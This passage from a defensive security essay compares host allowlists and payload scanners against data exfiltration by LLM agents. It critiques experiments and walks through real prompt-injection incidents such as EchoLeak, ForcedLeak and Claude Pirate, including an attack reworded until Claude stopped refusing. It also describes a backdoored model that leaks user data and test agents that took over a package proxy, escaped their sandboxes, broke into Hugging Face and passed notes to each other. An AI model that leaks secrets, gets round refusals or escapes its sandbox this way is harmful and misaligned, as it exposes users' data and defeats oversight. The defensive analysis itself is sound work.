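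The difficulty of spotting leaks by inspecting contents is older than the web. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the program passing that data to the program's owner. The program might write to a file that its owner can read, or send the owner a message. It might also hide information in the bill for its services, or vary its load on the computer so that another program can read the signal from changes in speed.

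Lampson sorted these routes into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which are not meant to carry information. The surest rule was total isolation, under which the confined program calls no other program, but he considered it impractical. Cutting off an agent's network access is the equivalent and has the same drawback. Anything less requires the defender to find and block every channel, and Lampson doubted that there was "any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity.

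He was more optimistic than this line suggests on its own. He thought the number of channels was large but finite, and he argued that an operating system could be made trustworthy. But his solution for legitimate and covert channels, which he called masking, was to have the customer determine everything the program puts into the channel, rather than to recognise private data as it went past. For example, the customer can work out the bill from published prices, so the program cannot hide a message in the amount.

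A host allowlist comes close to total isolation for every host that isn't on it. A payload scanner lets a program choose its own messages and then tries to pick out the bad ones, an approach Lampson did not propose. Masking has a modern equivalent where a service needs very little from the agent. If a proxy composed every registry request from a fixed list of package names, the agent could no longer write the key into a request, though it could still signal by its choice of package. For a service that accepts free text or source code, a fixed list of permitted messages would make the agent useless.

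Covert channels leave even less for a scanner to find. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* lists channels that use invisible characters, the order of fields in a structured message, the choice between synonyms, and the size and timing of messages. According to the paper, an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message, so the aim is to limit how much can leak. Lampson had suggested a similar limit as an easier alternative to blocking covert channels completely.

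Borders and Prakash tried to measure that limit for web browsing. Their method predicts as much of each request as possible from earlier traffic and the rules of HTTP, then counts only the information it could not predict. This includes the choice of link. Following one of 64 links on a page can convey $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits, even though the address came from the page itself and contains nothing private. Eighteen such choices would be enough to convey the example key.

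The method removed 94% to 99.7% of the raw volume in half-hour sessions on six kinds of website. It left 37,218 bytes for web mail and 351 bytes for reading a blog. A cap near those levels would make stealing a large database very slow. But the example key fits into 13 bytes, so even the blog session had room for 27 copies of it. Limits on volume therefore protect large collections of data much better than they protect passwords and keys.

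### What decoding and exact matching recover

Supporters of scanning can reply that an attacker could use any encoding but will probably use a common one. A scanner can undo percent codes, Base64, hexadecimal and the usual compression formats, then search the result for secrets the company has registered, so it doesn't need to recognise secrets in general. Like the reference monitor described above, it can also remove invisible characters and replace look-alike letters from other alphabets before it searches.

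Scanning for exact matches to known secrets can stop many leaks. An agent that uploads a configuration file to a public debugging service has no reason to disguise the key inside it, so the scanner would catch it. The scanner would also block the key if an injected instruction told the agent to send it in plain text or ordinary Base64. False alarms are a serious problem for entropy rules but not for exact matching of long random secrets, so a defender can scan every part of every request without interrupting much legitimate work.

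Decoding helps less against an attacker who adapts. The attacker can apply encodings one after another, so ten common transformations give ten ways to disguise a key in one step, a hundred in two steps and a thousand in three. A scanner that keeps decoding until nothing changes can cover many of these combinations, though it takes longer. It still fails if the attacker invents a transformation or encrypts the key, and the attacker needs only one method that works. If the scanner is a commercial product, an attacker can get a copy and test methods in private.

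Classifiers trained to recognise disguised text don't reliably fill this gap, because they can fail on kinds of encoding they haven't seen. Revankar and colleagues trained text classifiers on eight families of encoding and tested them on a ninth. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen encoded text higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. A classifier built on DeBERTa, a widely used language model, averaged 0.846 across the nine families but fell to 0.295 on its worst, where it usually rated ordinary text as more suspicious than encoded text. A simpler classifier based on word statistics averaged 0.818, with a worst result of 0.552. In a separate test, regular expressions found none of the encodings that rearranged or spaced out characters.

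The averages are respectable, but an attacker can use the family on which the classifier does worst. Revankar and colleagues got much better results, an average of 0.997, from a detector that reads the model's internal activity while it produces the text. That detector is not a payload scanner, though. It needs access to the model's internals, which a proxy that receives only the finished request doesn't have, and companies that rent a model through an API usually don't either. On one of the models they tested, the detector also flagged every harmless task that involved encoding.

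The reply is also right that an attacker who knows the allowlist can look for a way through one of its hosts. Borders and Prakash observed that a filter on destinations doesn't stop someone from posting data on a permitted site that shows visitors' contributions to others, such as Wikipedia. A scanner with a copy of the key is therefore worth having for uploads to `code.example`, and it would catch the key in a file the agent uploaded by mistake. But if the injected instruction tells the agent to encrypt the file first, the request passes both the allowlist and the scanner.

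## What have experiments measured?

So far the case for checking destinations first has rested on how the two checks work. Few experiments have tested both checks on the same agent. In the most detailed one, Lan and colleagues gave an agent private data, let it read hostile web pages, and recorded what arrived at a server they controlled.

### An agent that summarises web pages

The agent used qwen2.5:7b, a small open model from 2024. The private data was visible in its context, and its standing instructions covered only the format of tool calls. The user always asked for a summary of a page. That page included a planted instruction to make a web request containing the data, supposedly to verify the agent's connection.

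The team varied where the planted text appeared (title, description, body or link text), whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the text asked for the secret whole or in four fragments. They tested each of the 16 configurations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs. In 423 runs (88%), at least one request reached the attacker's server, and in 95% of those the agent's answer looked harmless. The attack succeeded in 213 of 240 runs with redirects and 210 of 240 without, so redirects made almost no difference. In 120 control runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's server, so the planted text must have caused the requests.

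Lan and colleagues call their success rates a lower bound because they used simple, undisguised instructions. They also say that the set-up favoured the attacker, since the secret was in view and the standing instructions contained no warning. The simple instructions would lower the rate and the favourable set-up would raise it, so the 88% is neither a lower nor an upper bound for other agents. The attack did work often enough to test defences against it.

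### The comparison of defences

For the comparison, the team took one of the configurations in which the attack never failed: planted text in the body of the page, no redirects, and the secret sent whole. They ran it 30 times without any defence and 30 times with each of the following:

| Defence | Runs in which the agent attempted the leak | Share of attempts blocked | Share of runs in which a request reached the attacker |
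|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 1.000 |
| Hardened system prompt | 66.7% | 0% | 0.667 |
| Delimiter tags | 100% | 0% | 1.000 |
| Hardened prompt and tags | 56.7% | 0% | 0.567 |
| Host allowlist | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Redirect rule | 83.3% | 100% | 0 |
| Keyword filter | 23.3% | 100% | 0 |
| Entropy rule | 0% | no attempts | 0 |
| All of the above | 0% | no attempts | 0 |

The hardened system prompt told the model never to follow instructions from web content. The delimiter tags marked the fetched text as untrusted data. The redirect rule, despite its name, was an address blocklist that refused bare IP addresses, a few top-level domains with a bad reputation, and paths containing words such as `steal` or `collect`.

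Prompt-based defences were much less effective than checking the model's requests. The tags alone had no effect. With the hardened prompt, 20 of 30 attacks still succeeded. Adding the tags reduced this to 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Even the larger effect of the prompt may depend on how the attacker phrased the instruction. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) rewrote one injected instruction in five ways and tried each version ten times on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Success rates for the different versions ranged from 0% to 100%. Repeating one wording 30 times therefore gives better evidence about that wording than about the defence. An attacker can also try several wordings. Rahman and Kim calculate that at least one of three randomly chosen versions would have worked 96% of the time.

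Standing instructions were also unreliable. Removing the model's confidentiality policy raised the leak rate only from 31.9% to 38.1%, a smaller change than the difference between two runs of an identical set-up. A much broader policy, which banned sending the secret "in any form", reduced the rate to zero. Removing that phrase but keeping the list of specific prohibitions raised it to 48.8%.

The table doesn't show that the allowlist is better than the content filters, because all of them had zero leaks. The allowlist had four entries, three for an imaginary company and one for `example.com`, and accepted only exact matches. Lan and colleagues deliberately chose an attacker's host that no reasonable list would include. An exact-match allowlist always blocks an unlisted host, so 30,000 runs would have given the same result as 30. The runs confirm that the software worked, but they don't show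 what happens when the attacker has an account on a listed host. For the content filters, zero leaks in 30 runs is weaker evidence, since it is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 10%.

The attacks also did not adapt to the defences. For example, the redirect rule forbade the word `collect` in a path, and the attacker's address in the paper's examples has the path `/collect`. An attacker who knew the rule would rename the path.

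The comparison also did not measure how much legitimate work each defence blocks, so a proxy that refused every request would have scored as well as the allowlist. The paper reports a false positive rate of zero because the agent did not contact the attacker unprompted in any of the 120 control runs. That rate doesn't measure the filters' effect on ordinary traffic.

The hostile page still reached the model in every allowlist run, so either its host was on the list or the list did not apply to fetching pages. If all the agent's traffic had gone through one proxy with that list, the agent could not have summarised unlisted pages. The experiment does not measure this limitation, which would be severe for a summarising agent.

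### Zeros that the filters do not explain

The results for the keyword filter are hard to reconcile with each other. According to the table, the agent attempted the leak in 7 of 30 runs (23.3%), and the filter blocked all seven. Lan and colleagues suggest that the filter triggered so rarely because the model sometimes encoded or reformatted the secret. But a filter that doesn't recognise a secret lets the request through. If their explanation were right, most of the other 23 runs should have ended with data at the attacker's server, but the table shows no such runs.

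The agent may have made no request at all in those 23 runs. If so, something other than the filter must have stopped it, because the agent made the request every time when there were no defences. A filter that inspects requests after the model writes them has no obvious way to prevent the model from writing them.

The entropy rule raises the same problem more clearly, since the agent attempted nothing in 30 runs. The paper attributes this to the model avoiding high-entropy parameters when such monitoring is active. That would require the model to have information about the monitoring, but the description of the rule doesn't mention giving it any.

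The rule might also have had nothing to catch. The paper's example key, `SECRET_API_KEY_12345`, has 20 characters. The letter E and the underscore occur three times each, and 14 other characters occur once, so its entropy is

$$H = 14\cdot\frac{1}{20}\log_2 20 + 2\cdot\frac{3}{20}\log_2\frac{20}{3} \approx 3.85$$

bits per character, which is below the rule's threshold of 4.0. If the defence runs used this key, a working entropy rule would have let it pass unencoded every time, and the result should have been close to 1.000. A slightly stricter setting would have caught it: *SecretSifter* (2026), a tool that looks for secrets in live web traffic, has a default threshold of 3.5.

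The example key, however, is unusually easy for the keyword filter to catch. It contains `secret` and `api_key`, which are both on the filter's list, so a case-insensitive filter would match the key itself, whatever the parameter's name.

Several faults could produce these numbers. The software may have counted attempts differently under each defence, or a filter may have disabled the web tool. The run logs could identify the cause. Without that check, the zeros for the keyword filter and the entropy rule are poor evidence that payload scanning works, and they don't establish that it fails either.

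### Splitting the secret

In half of the 480 runs, the agent was asked to send the secret in four fragments. Lan and colleagues measured the effect of splitting with Leak@k, the share of runs in which any part of the private data appears in the first k requests. Leak@1 fell from 0.967 for whole secrets to 0.263 for split ones, and they present this 73% drop as a gain in stealth.

Multiplying the published rates by the number of runs gives the counts behind these averages. Each cell covers 60 runs:

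| Position of the planted text | Whole secret: a request arrived | Whole secret: private data in the first request | Split secret: a request arrived | Split secret: private data in the first request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 60 | 60 | 48 | 14 |
| Description | 58 | 54 | 39 | 8 |
| Title | 60 | 58 | 52 | 11 |
| Link text | 60 | 60 | 46 | 30 |
| Total | 238 | 232 | 185 | 63 |

The paper's definition of private data includes a single fragment. An agent that correctly follows the splitting instruction puts a fragment in its first request, so Leak@1 should roughly equal the share of runs in which a request arrived. However, in 122 runs a request arrived but the first one did not count as a leak.

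The agent may have bungled the instruction and sent requests without a usable fragment, in which case the drop would mostly measure failed attacks. The paper reports that longer, multi-step instructions made the attack less reliable. Alternatively, the counting software may not have recognised four-character fragments. That would support the claim about stealth, but it would also mean that the software did not apply the published definition.

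Leak@3 can't be lower than Leak@1, because a run with private data in its first request also has it in its first three. But for split secrets the paper reports 0.158 for Leak@3 and 0.263 for Leak@1, so something is wrong with the measure.

The attacker needs all the fragments, and the paper defines a completion rate for this but gives no value. In its worked example, four fragments of four characters cover only 16 of the key's 20 characters, leaving out the final `2345`.

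The team also never ran a split attack against the filters, because the comparison of defences used only whole secrets. The abstract's claim that splitting bypasses simple DLP is very likely true, since a four-character fragment has so little entropy, but it follows from arithmetic rather than from these runs.

### Encodings against a scanner

Rahman and Kim come closer to testing against an attacker who adapts. Their agent takes a single step, in which it reads a page and then either answers the user or makes a request. The tools record requests without sending them. The experiment treats one host as trusted and counts a leak if the secret appears in a request to any other host or in the answer to the user.

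They built two scanners. The simpler one looks for the exact secret. The more elaborate one first removes separators and undoes Base64, hexadecimal and reversal. The injected text asked GPT-4o to send the secret in various forms, with 20 trials for each, and a leak counted if the secret was recoverable from the request:

| Form of the secret | No scanner | Exact match | Decoding, then exact match |
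|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Reversed | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Hexadecimal | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| Base64 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| With hyphens | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| With spaces | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| ROT13 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Caesar shift | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Base32 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The exact-match scanner stopped only the plain secret. The decoding scanner also stopped every encoded form the team had written it to handle. The last three rows show encodings the team had held back. ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, got past the decoding scanner in all 20 trials.

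The last two rows are not evidence that the scanner works, because those attacks failed even without it. GPT-4o could not write Base32 correctly when the researchers asked for it directly. It could do a Caesar shift, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, but it didn't follow the injected request for one. An agent with a shell could run a program to do the Base32 encoding.

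The scanner had no leaks in earlier tests but failed completely on ROT13, and the earlier results gave no sign of this weakness. A defender could add ROT13 to the decoder in a few minutes, so the failure itself matters less than the order of the tests. The team fixed the scanner's rules and then tried something else, as a real attacker would.

In the same paper, nothing leaked when the allowlist contained only the trusted host. Rahman and Kim state that this is true by construction, since their definition never counts a request to the trusted host as a leak. They did not test attacks through a listed host, splitting, or letting the agent try again after a refusal.

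Their experiment does show why software outside the model should compare host names. In one set of trials, the attacker's host name resembled a subdomain of the trusted host, and GPT-4o sent the secret there 70% of the time. In one reply it called the destination "the trusted collector". An exact name comparison would have blocked that host every time.

The leak rates may not carry over to current products. When the researchers tried similar pages on ChatGPT, which has its own protections around the model, none of 48 valid trials leaked the secret. However, they checked only ChatGPT's replies and connected no tools that could have sent data out. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and a newer model may follow fewer injected instructions but may also be better at writing unusual encodings.

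### Encoded data in retrieval requests

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* tests an attack called Back-Reveal, in which the attacker trains the model before the victim downloads it. The authors trained three open models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, to react to ordinary terms from fields such as livestreaming or dementia care. When a user's question contains the chosen terms, the model looks up what it has stored about the user, encodes it in Base64, and puts it into what looks like a search of a documentation service, which the attacker runs.

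For each combination of model, field and number of trigger terms, the trained models did this on 94% to 99% of 1,000 triggering questions. The behaviour appeared on at most 1.2% of 5,000 general questions, and on at most 0.3% with two or more trigger terms. Scores on a standard test of conversation fell by less than 1%, so a user trying the model would probably notice nothing.

The paper also reports that the attack gets past several defences, but all of them inspect incoming text. Rerankers sort retrieved passages by relevance, and the two filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, check those passages for injected instructions. When the attacker's server returned only relevant information, at least 98.8% of its passages got through. This is to be expected, because the passages were harmless and the private data had already left in the request. The results therefore don't show how well payload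 scanning or host allowlists work. The authors recommend both for outgoing requests but leave testing them to later work.

A scanner on outgoing requests might have caught many of these requests, because the encoding is ordinary Base64 and a long Base64 string usually has an entropy well above 4.0 bits per character. But an attacker who trains the model could train it to use an encoding that the scanner misses. A host allowlist would block requests to the fake documentation service with either encoding, unless someone had added the service to the list.

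### Text scanners by encoding

Revankar and colleagues tested text classifiers on nine encoding families, with 100 to 200 examples of each. The DeBERTa-based classifier had an AUC of 0.986 for messages hidden in word lengths, but its worst result was 0.295, for a phonetic substitution. The paper also reports 0.820 for acrostics and 0.794 for messages hidden in the choice of synonyms. These results come from the output of one model, with one random seed.

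A second test used simpler encodings, including Base64, hexadecimal and reversed text, with 1,266 injection attempts and 1,050 harmless replies. The share of digits in a reply alone gave an AUC of 0.874, so basic statistics can be fairly effective against encodings like these. The regular expressions that missed every spaced-out or rearranged secret were run in this test, but the paper doesn't say how many examples of each encoding they were tried on.

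Another baseline, perplexity, measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. Its AUC of 0.518 is barely better than guessing, but the paper gives it for three different sets of data, so it is unclear which set the figure describes.

All these classifiers read a model's replies, not its network requests. A reply in this study could run to 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), while a query in a URL may have only a few, which gives a classifier less text to examine. Detectors also tend to score lower in realistic tests than in controlled ones. The AUC of the paper's own detector, which reads the model's internal activity, fell from 0.997 in the nine-family test to 0.677 on 126 scenarios with an agent and tools. In many of those scenarios, the model refused the attack or left the encoding to a tool. Adding a second reading, taken before the model begins to write, raised the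 AUC to 0.918.

### The missing test

No published experiment appears to have tested both a host allowlist and a payload scanner against an adaptive attacker. The allowlist's perfect scores in the two comparisons follow from its definition, so they add little evidence beyond the argument for using one. The evidence that scanners fail is more informative but limited. It comes from 20 trials with one encoding and one model, against a scanner that the researchers wrote themselves. Neither comparison included a commercial DLP product or the kind of covert channel that *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* describes, such as a key encoded in whitespace.

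In a fair test, the attacker would know which hosts are on the list and how the scanner works, and could encode data, split it and try repeatedly. Testers would also send a normal day's work through the same proxy and count the legitimate requests that each defence blocks. Most importantly, the attacker could open an account on a listed host, since an attacker who can do that would have little reason to use an unlisted one.

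## How can data leave through a host that is on the list?

A host name identifies a service, but not who will read what the agent sends there. The proxy forwards an upload to an attacker's account on `code.example` just as it forwards one to the company's account, because both uploads go to the same host name and differ in the account, path or access token.

Attackers can plan to send data through a listed host because vendors publish their default lists. *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* (2026), a guide from the security company PromptArmor, notes that an attacker who knows how many people use OpenAI's preset can target the domains on it. Simon Willison, a software developer who catalogues exfiltration attacks on his blog, wrote in 2025 that an agent's web-fetch tool should be safe if nobody can exfiltrate data through any of its listed domains, but he called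 finding domains that meet this condition "a tricky proposition".

In several documented cases, the allowlist was in the user's browser instead of at an egress proxy. Many assistants display their answers as web pages, and the browser fetches images in them without a click. A website can restrict this by sending the browser a Content Security Policy (CSP), a set of rules that includes which hosts the page may load images and scripts from. If an injected instruction makes the model write an image address containing private data, the CSP determines whether the browser requests it. A CSP normally decides by host name, as the proxy does, so these cases are relevant to both.

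Host allowlists had known weaknesses before language models had tools. *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, a 2016 study by Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, looked at policies meant to stop hostile scripts from running in a page, rather than to keep private data in. It found that most policies gave little protection against such scripts, often because a listed host also served files that an attacker could use to run other code.

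### Hosts that accept content from anyone

In November 2025, PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Antigravity, Google's code editor with a built-in agent. According to Willison, a web page disguised as an integration guide led the agent to collect code and cloud credentials from the user's project and open a URL containing them. The default allowlist for Antigravity's browser tool included `webhook.site`, which gives anyone a URL and shows them every request sent to it. Developers use the site for testing, but an attacker can use it to collect stolen data without running a server.

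Another safeguard in Antigravity denied the agent access to the credentials file, but the agent read the file with a shell command. That left the allowlist as the last barrier. Google had already listed data exfiltration through prompt injection as a known issue that it was working to fix.

Most entries are less obviously unsuitable than `webhook.site`. In a case from January 2026, the CSP of Superhuman, an email product with a built-in assistant, allowed images from `docs.google.com`. That host also serves Google Forms, which can store data sent in an ordinary GET request. An instruction hidden in one email led the assistant to send the contents of dozens of others to an attacker's form through the request the browser made when it tried to load an image. Superhuman treated the report as a high-priority incident and issued a fix.

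Many companies keep their documents on `docs.google.com`, so they have good reason to list it. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*, a set-up guide for one of its agents, uses that host as the example of an address to trust. The product removes URLs by default, but a customer who copies the example may open the route that the Superhuman attack used.

Data can also leave through package registries and code hosts. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) points out that anyone with a free account can publish a package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, so an injected instruction could make an agent publish private data as a package. On GitHub, the agent could put the data in a public repository or a gist, which is a short shared file. The attacker doesn't need to own the account in either case, because anyone can read what the agent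 publishes with the user's credentials. A rule that allows only the company's account therefore isn't enough unless it also stops the agent from making anything public.

PromptArmor warns that an attacker can also leave new instructions on GitHub for an agent that is already following injected text. Allowlisting a shared host like GitHub then lets the attacker both send instructions to the agent and receive data from it.

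A broad entry for a cloud provider's domain can cover a machine that the attacker rents. The security researcher Johann Rehberger showed this with Codex in 2025, in Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent*. The "Common dependencies" preset allowed `azure.com` and its subdomains, so Rehberger rented a virtual machine from Microsoft's Azure cloud and gave it a name under `cloudapp.azure.com`. Text in a GitHub issue then led the agent to install a program that let him control its environment remotely, with access to its source code and environment variables, where developers often keep keys.

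Rehberger reported this to OpenAI on June 10, 2025, and OpenAI closed the report the same day as not applicable. OpenAI's documentation warns about the risks of internet access, but a user who chooses a preset for installing software probably doesn't expect it to include every machine that Azure's customers rent. According to PromptArmor, the attack still worked in May 2026. Users can guard against it by listing the exact host that the project needs.

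### A listed API and the attacker's own key

Data can leave through any allowed service that accepts data from more than one customer, even if the service publishes nothing. In October 2025, Rehberger demonstrated this with Anthropic's API in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, could run code in a sandbox whose default network setting, "Package managers only", also allowed `api.anthropic.com`.

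Anthropic's API has a Files service, which stores files for later use with the model. Rehberger hid instructions in a document that he asked Claude to summarise. The instructions led Claude to save the user's last conversation to a file and upload it with the attacker's API key, so the file went to the attacker's account. Each upload could be up to 30 MB. Claude sometimes refused, apparently because the visible API key looked suspicious, but Rehberger eventually found a version that worked reliably.

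This attack is hard to catch with a payload scanner as well as with an allowlist, because both the host and the key were genuine. The attacker's key isn't on the company's list of secrets, and a rule that blocks anything in the format of an Anthropic key would also block every legitimate request to the API, since each one carries such a key. It's more useful to check whose key it is. Rehberger suggested that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. A company could enforce a similar rule at a proxy that terminates TLS. The relay that Houlamy and colleagues built for their benchmarks also blocks this attack, since it doesn't forward file uploads.

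Anthropic closed Rehberger's report within an hour because it considered the problem a model safety issue outside the scope of its bug programme. Five days later, it confirmed that such vulnerabilities were in scope and that it should not have closed the report. Willison reports that the following January, PromptArmor used the same route to take files from another Anthropic product, the agent Claude Cowork, whose default allowlist also included the API.

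PromptArmor warns that an attacker can get data out through any service that accepts authenticated uploads, such as Anthropic's API, if the attacker can supply the credentials. This covers most services with user accounts, including many that look safe because they publish nothing.

### Redirects from a listed host

A redirect is a server's reply that sends the client to another address. Many ordinary websites have pages that forward visitors to whatever address the link contains, for example to count clicks. An attacker can write a link that begins at such a site and ends at `collector.test`. OpenAI gives this as one reason why ChatGPT doesn't rely on a list of trusted sites when it opens links, because a check on the first domain alone can approve a link that ends somewhere else. OpenAI describes the mechanism without citing a particular incident. It chose to check the exact URL instead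 of the host.

The risk from redirects depends on where the check happens. If the agent's client follows a redirect to `collector.test`, it has to open a new connection, which an egress proxy checks and refuses. A redirect can get through if a tool checks only the first address itself and then lets its networking library follow redirects. In the running example, all traffic passes through the proxy, so a redirect to an unlisted host doesn't help the attacker. Lan and colleagues' runs with redirects don't test this, because they had no allowlist in place.

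### A listed domain that changed hands

An IP address or domain name may pass to a new owner while it is still on an allowlist. In July 2025, the security company Noma found a case of this, which it called ForcedLeak, in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents that work with customer records. One of the domains on Salesforce's allowlist had expired, and anyone could buy it for about $5 (The Hacker News, 2025).

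Noma began the attack by putting instructions in the description field of a web form that collects prospective customers' details. When an employee later asked the agent to deal with the enquiry, the agent also followed those instructions. It looked up other customers' email addresses and wrote them into the URL of an image on the expired domain, which Noma had bought. The CSP still listed the domain, so the browser requested the image and sent the email addresses with the request.

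Salesforce recovered the domain and, according to Willison, audited and corrected its CSP. Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* reports that on September 8 Salesforce also began enforcing a list of trusted URLs for its agents, which it described to customers as "a crucial defense-in-depth control". These changes are reasonable, but the CSP allowlist and the new list both need maintenance.

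The original list shows why allowlists are difficult to maintain. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025), a forum repost of Noma's report, reproduces the CSP's rule for images, which allowed 22 host patterns. Several look like leftovers from development work. The list also included `*.amazonaws.com`, and PromptArmor notes that any Amazon cloud customer can create a name under that domain. An attacker might therefore not have needed the expired domain, and recovering it would have closed only one route.

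A defender can reduce this risk by removing an entry as soon as the service behind it closes and by periodically checking who owns the remaining domains. However, the defender can't ensure that another company renews its domain.

### Services that fetch on the agent's behalf

Some services on the list will contact other hosts on request. In early 2025, researchers at Aim Security found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to an employee's emails and files. The attack exploiting it relied on such a service. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack from Aim's account.

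The attacker sent the employee an email containing instructions written to look like ordinary business text. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the instructions. Its answer included an image whose address contained private data. The CSP would have blocked a request to the attacker's server, but it allowed requests to a Microsoft Teams service that fetches web pages to make previews, and that service would fetch any address it was given. The browser contacted the Teams service without the employee having to click on anything, and the service then contacted the attacker's server.

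When a server sends a redirect, the client makes the second request itself, so the client's proxy can still block it. In EchoLeak, a Microsoft service made the second request, so the browser's rules didn't apply to it. An egress proxy would have had the same problem, because it would have seen only a connection to a listed Microsoft host.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim published its findings on June 11. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the United States' National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes include having Copilot strip certain links and images from incoming messages and, reportedly, letting customers keep external messages out of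 some of Copilot's work. These measures make an injection less likely to succeed, but they don't limit what the preview service can fetch.

The Teams service fetched outside addresses by design. A service that isn't designed to do this can still become a route out if somebody takes control of it. In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests of hacking skills took over a package proxy that they were allowed to reach and used its internet access to leave their sandboxes. They then broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for material to help with their test tasks. OpenAI dates the escape to July 8 and the intrusion to July 11–13. It reports that it connected the two on July 20, then blocked the sandboxes' access to the proxy and later removed the proxy from the sandboxes.

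No outside attacker was involved, and the agents were looking for answers to their tests, not trying to leak secrets. But a connection that lets an agent fetch answers from the internet can also carry a key out. An allowlist entry therefore grants access to whatever the listed service can reach, even if only by misusing that service. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) makes this point and adds that people usually judge an entry by what data could leave through it, and tend to overlook that the service runs software with flaws and may have its own internet connection.

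The agents had also used the package proxy to leave notes for each other. They used a password that OpenAI had given all of them for downloading packages, so they didn't have to break anything. Any shared service that agents can write to has this weakness, since an agent with private data could leave the data there for an agent with internet access. Houlamy and colleagues point out that a policy that restricts only destinations prevents neither the notes nor the escape, because both went through a permitted service. None of the eight evaluation frameworks they compared, including their own, fully prevents this kind of misuse.

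GitLab has four pieces of advice for anyone who puts such a service on a list. The first is to block the functions that a client doesn't need. For example, an agent that installs packages has no reason to use a package proxy's administration pages or renew its access tokens. Blocking these functions removes a good deal of software that an agent could attack, but it isn't sufficient. After an earlier break-in, OpenAI blocked the vulnerable functions on July 5 and 6 and limited the kinds of request that agents could make. The agents got out through a different flaw two days later.

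GitLab also advises limiting the package proxy's own outbound connections to the registries it serves. This is probably the most valuable of the four measures, because it can still work after someone takes over the package proxy, if a separate firewall enforces it. But if the registries accept uploads from anyone, whoever controls the package proxy could still publish data there.

The third recommendation is to monitor the service. Traffic to a package proxy normally consists of short connections and small downloads, so unusual behaviour should stand out. GitLab suggests alerts for connections that stay open, large outgoing transfers, repeated requests for packages that don't exist, and any use of administrative functions. Somebody must also act on the alerts. On June 27, a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious traffic in OpenAI's research environment. Staff traced it to a test in which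 agents were misusing the package proxy, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

GitLab recommends treating every internal service that an untrusted program can reach as if it were open to the internet. Companies often postpone updates to internal services or let many machines share one password because they assume that only trusted software can connect, but an agent that reads text from strangers should not count as trusted.

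### Questions to ask of each entry

Before adding a host, a defender should ask whether the task needs it. If it does, PromptArmor suggests asking who controls the domain, whether the service gives users addresses whose traffic they can monitor, whether it accepts uploads with an attacker's key, and whether the agent could submit content somewhere an attacker controls. EchoLeak and the package proxy are reasons to also ask what the service itself can contact.

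All three entries in the running example are bare names, so they don't cover subdomains that a stranger could create. Suppose that the domains belong to established companies, which makes a lapse unlikely, though the defender should still check occasionally. The other answers depend on what each service offers. For typical services, they would look like this:

| Question | `model.example` | `packages.example` | `code.example` |
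|---|---|---|---|
| What does the agent need to do there? | request text from the model | search for and download packages | download and upload source code |
| Could it send data to an attacker's account? | yes, with the attacker's key | yes, by publishing a package | yes, with the attacker's access token |
| Could it make data public from the company's account? | usually not | yes, if it holds a publishing token | yes, in a public repository |
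| What could the service contact for the agent? | the open web, if it offers web search | usually nothing | any host, if it runs uploaded code |

For `model.example`, a relay like the one Houlamy and colleagues built would limit the agent to the one function it needs. The defender can also switch off any web search the provider runs for the model.

The agent only reads from `packages.example`, so the defender can block publishing with a rule on the method and path, and should keep any publishing token out of the agent's environment. The agent could still leak data through its choice of packages. If the registry shows public download counts, an attacker who had published several packages could use them to learn which ones the agent downloaded, though this would be slow and conspicuous. If the company runs its own package proxy between the agent and the registry, GitLab's advice applies to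 that proxy.

`code.example` is the hardest of the three to defend, because the agent's job requires it to upload material that the defender can't specify in advance. If the egress proxy terminates TLS, a rule on the URL path can limit uploads to the company's own projects. The company can also forbid public repositories in the code host's settings. Otherwise, an injected instruction could make the agent publish the code in one, and the attacker wouldn't need an account on the host.

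Many code hosts automatically run a project's tests after each upload (the last row of the table), on machines with their own internet access. An agent could upload a "test" that sends the key to `collector.test`, and the request would never pass through the agent's egress proxy. GitLab lists these test machines among systems with the same structure as an agent's sandbox. The company should give the machines their own allowlist and keep secrets off them, or require a person to read the agent's changes before the tests start.

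Some tasks don't need all three hosts. PromptArmor recommends a separate environment, with its own list, for each use of Codex. An agent that only updates a project's libraries, for example, can work on a copy that a developer has already downloaded and leave its changes there for the developer to upload. Its list can then leave out `code.example`.

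## How does traffic get past the check itself?

An upload to an attacker's account on `code.example` gets out because the allowlist permits that host. The proxy applies the list correctly, so the fix is to narrow or remove the entry. But data can also reach `collector.test`, which isn't on the list. In that case the list is correct but isn't properly enforced, so editing it won't help, and an auditor won't find the problem by reading it.

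### A listed name outside, another inside

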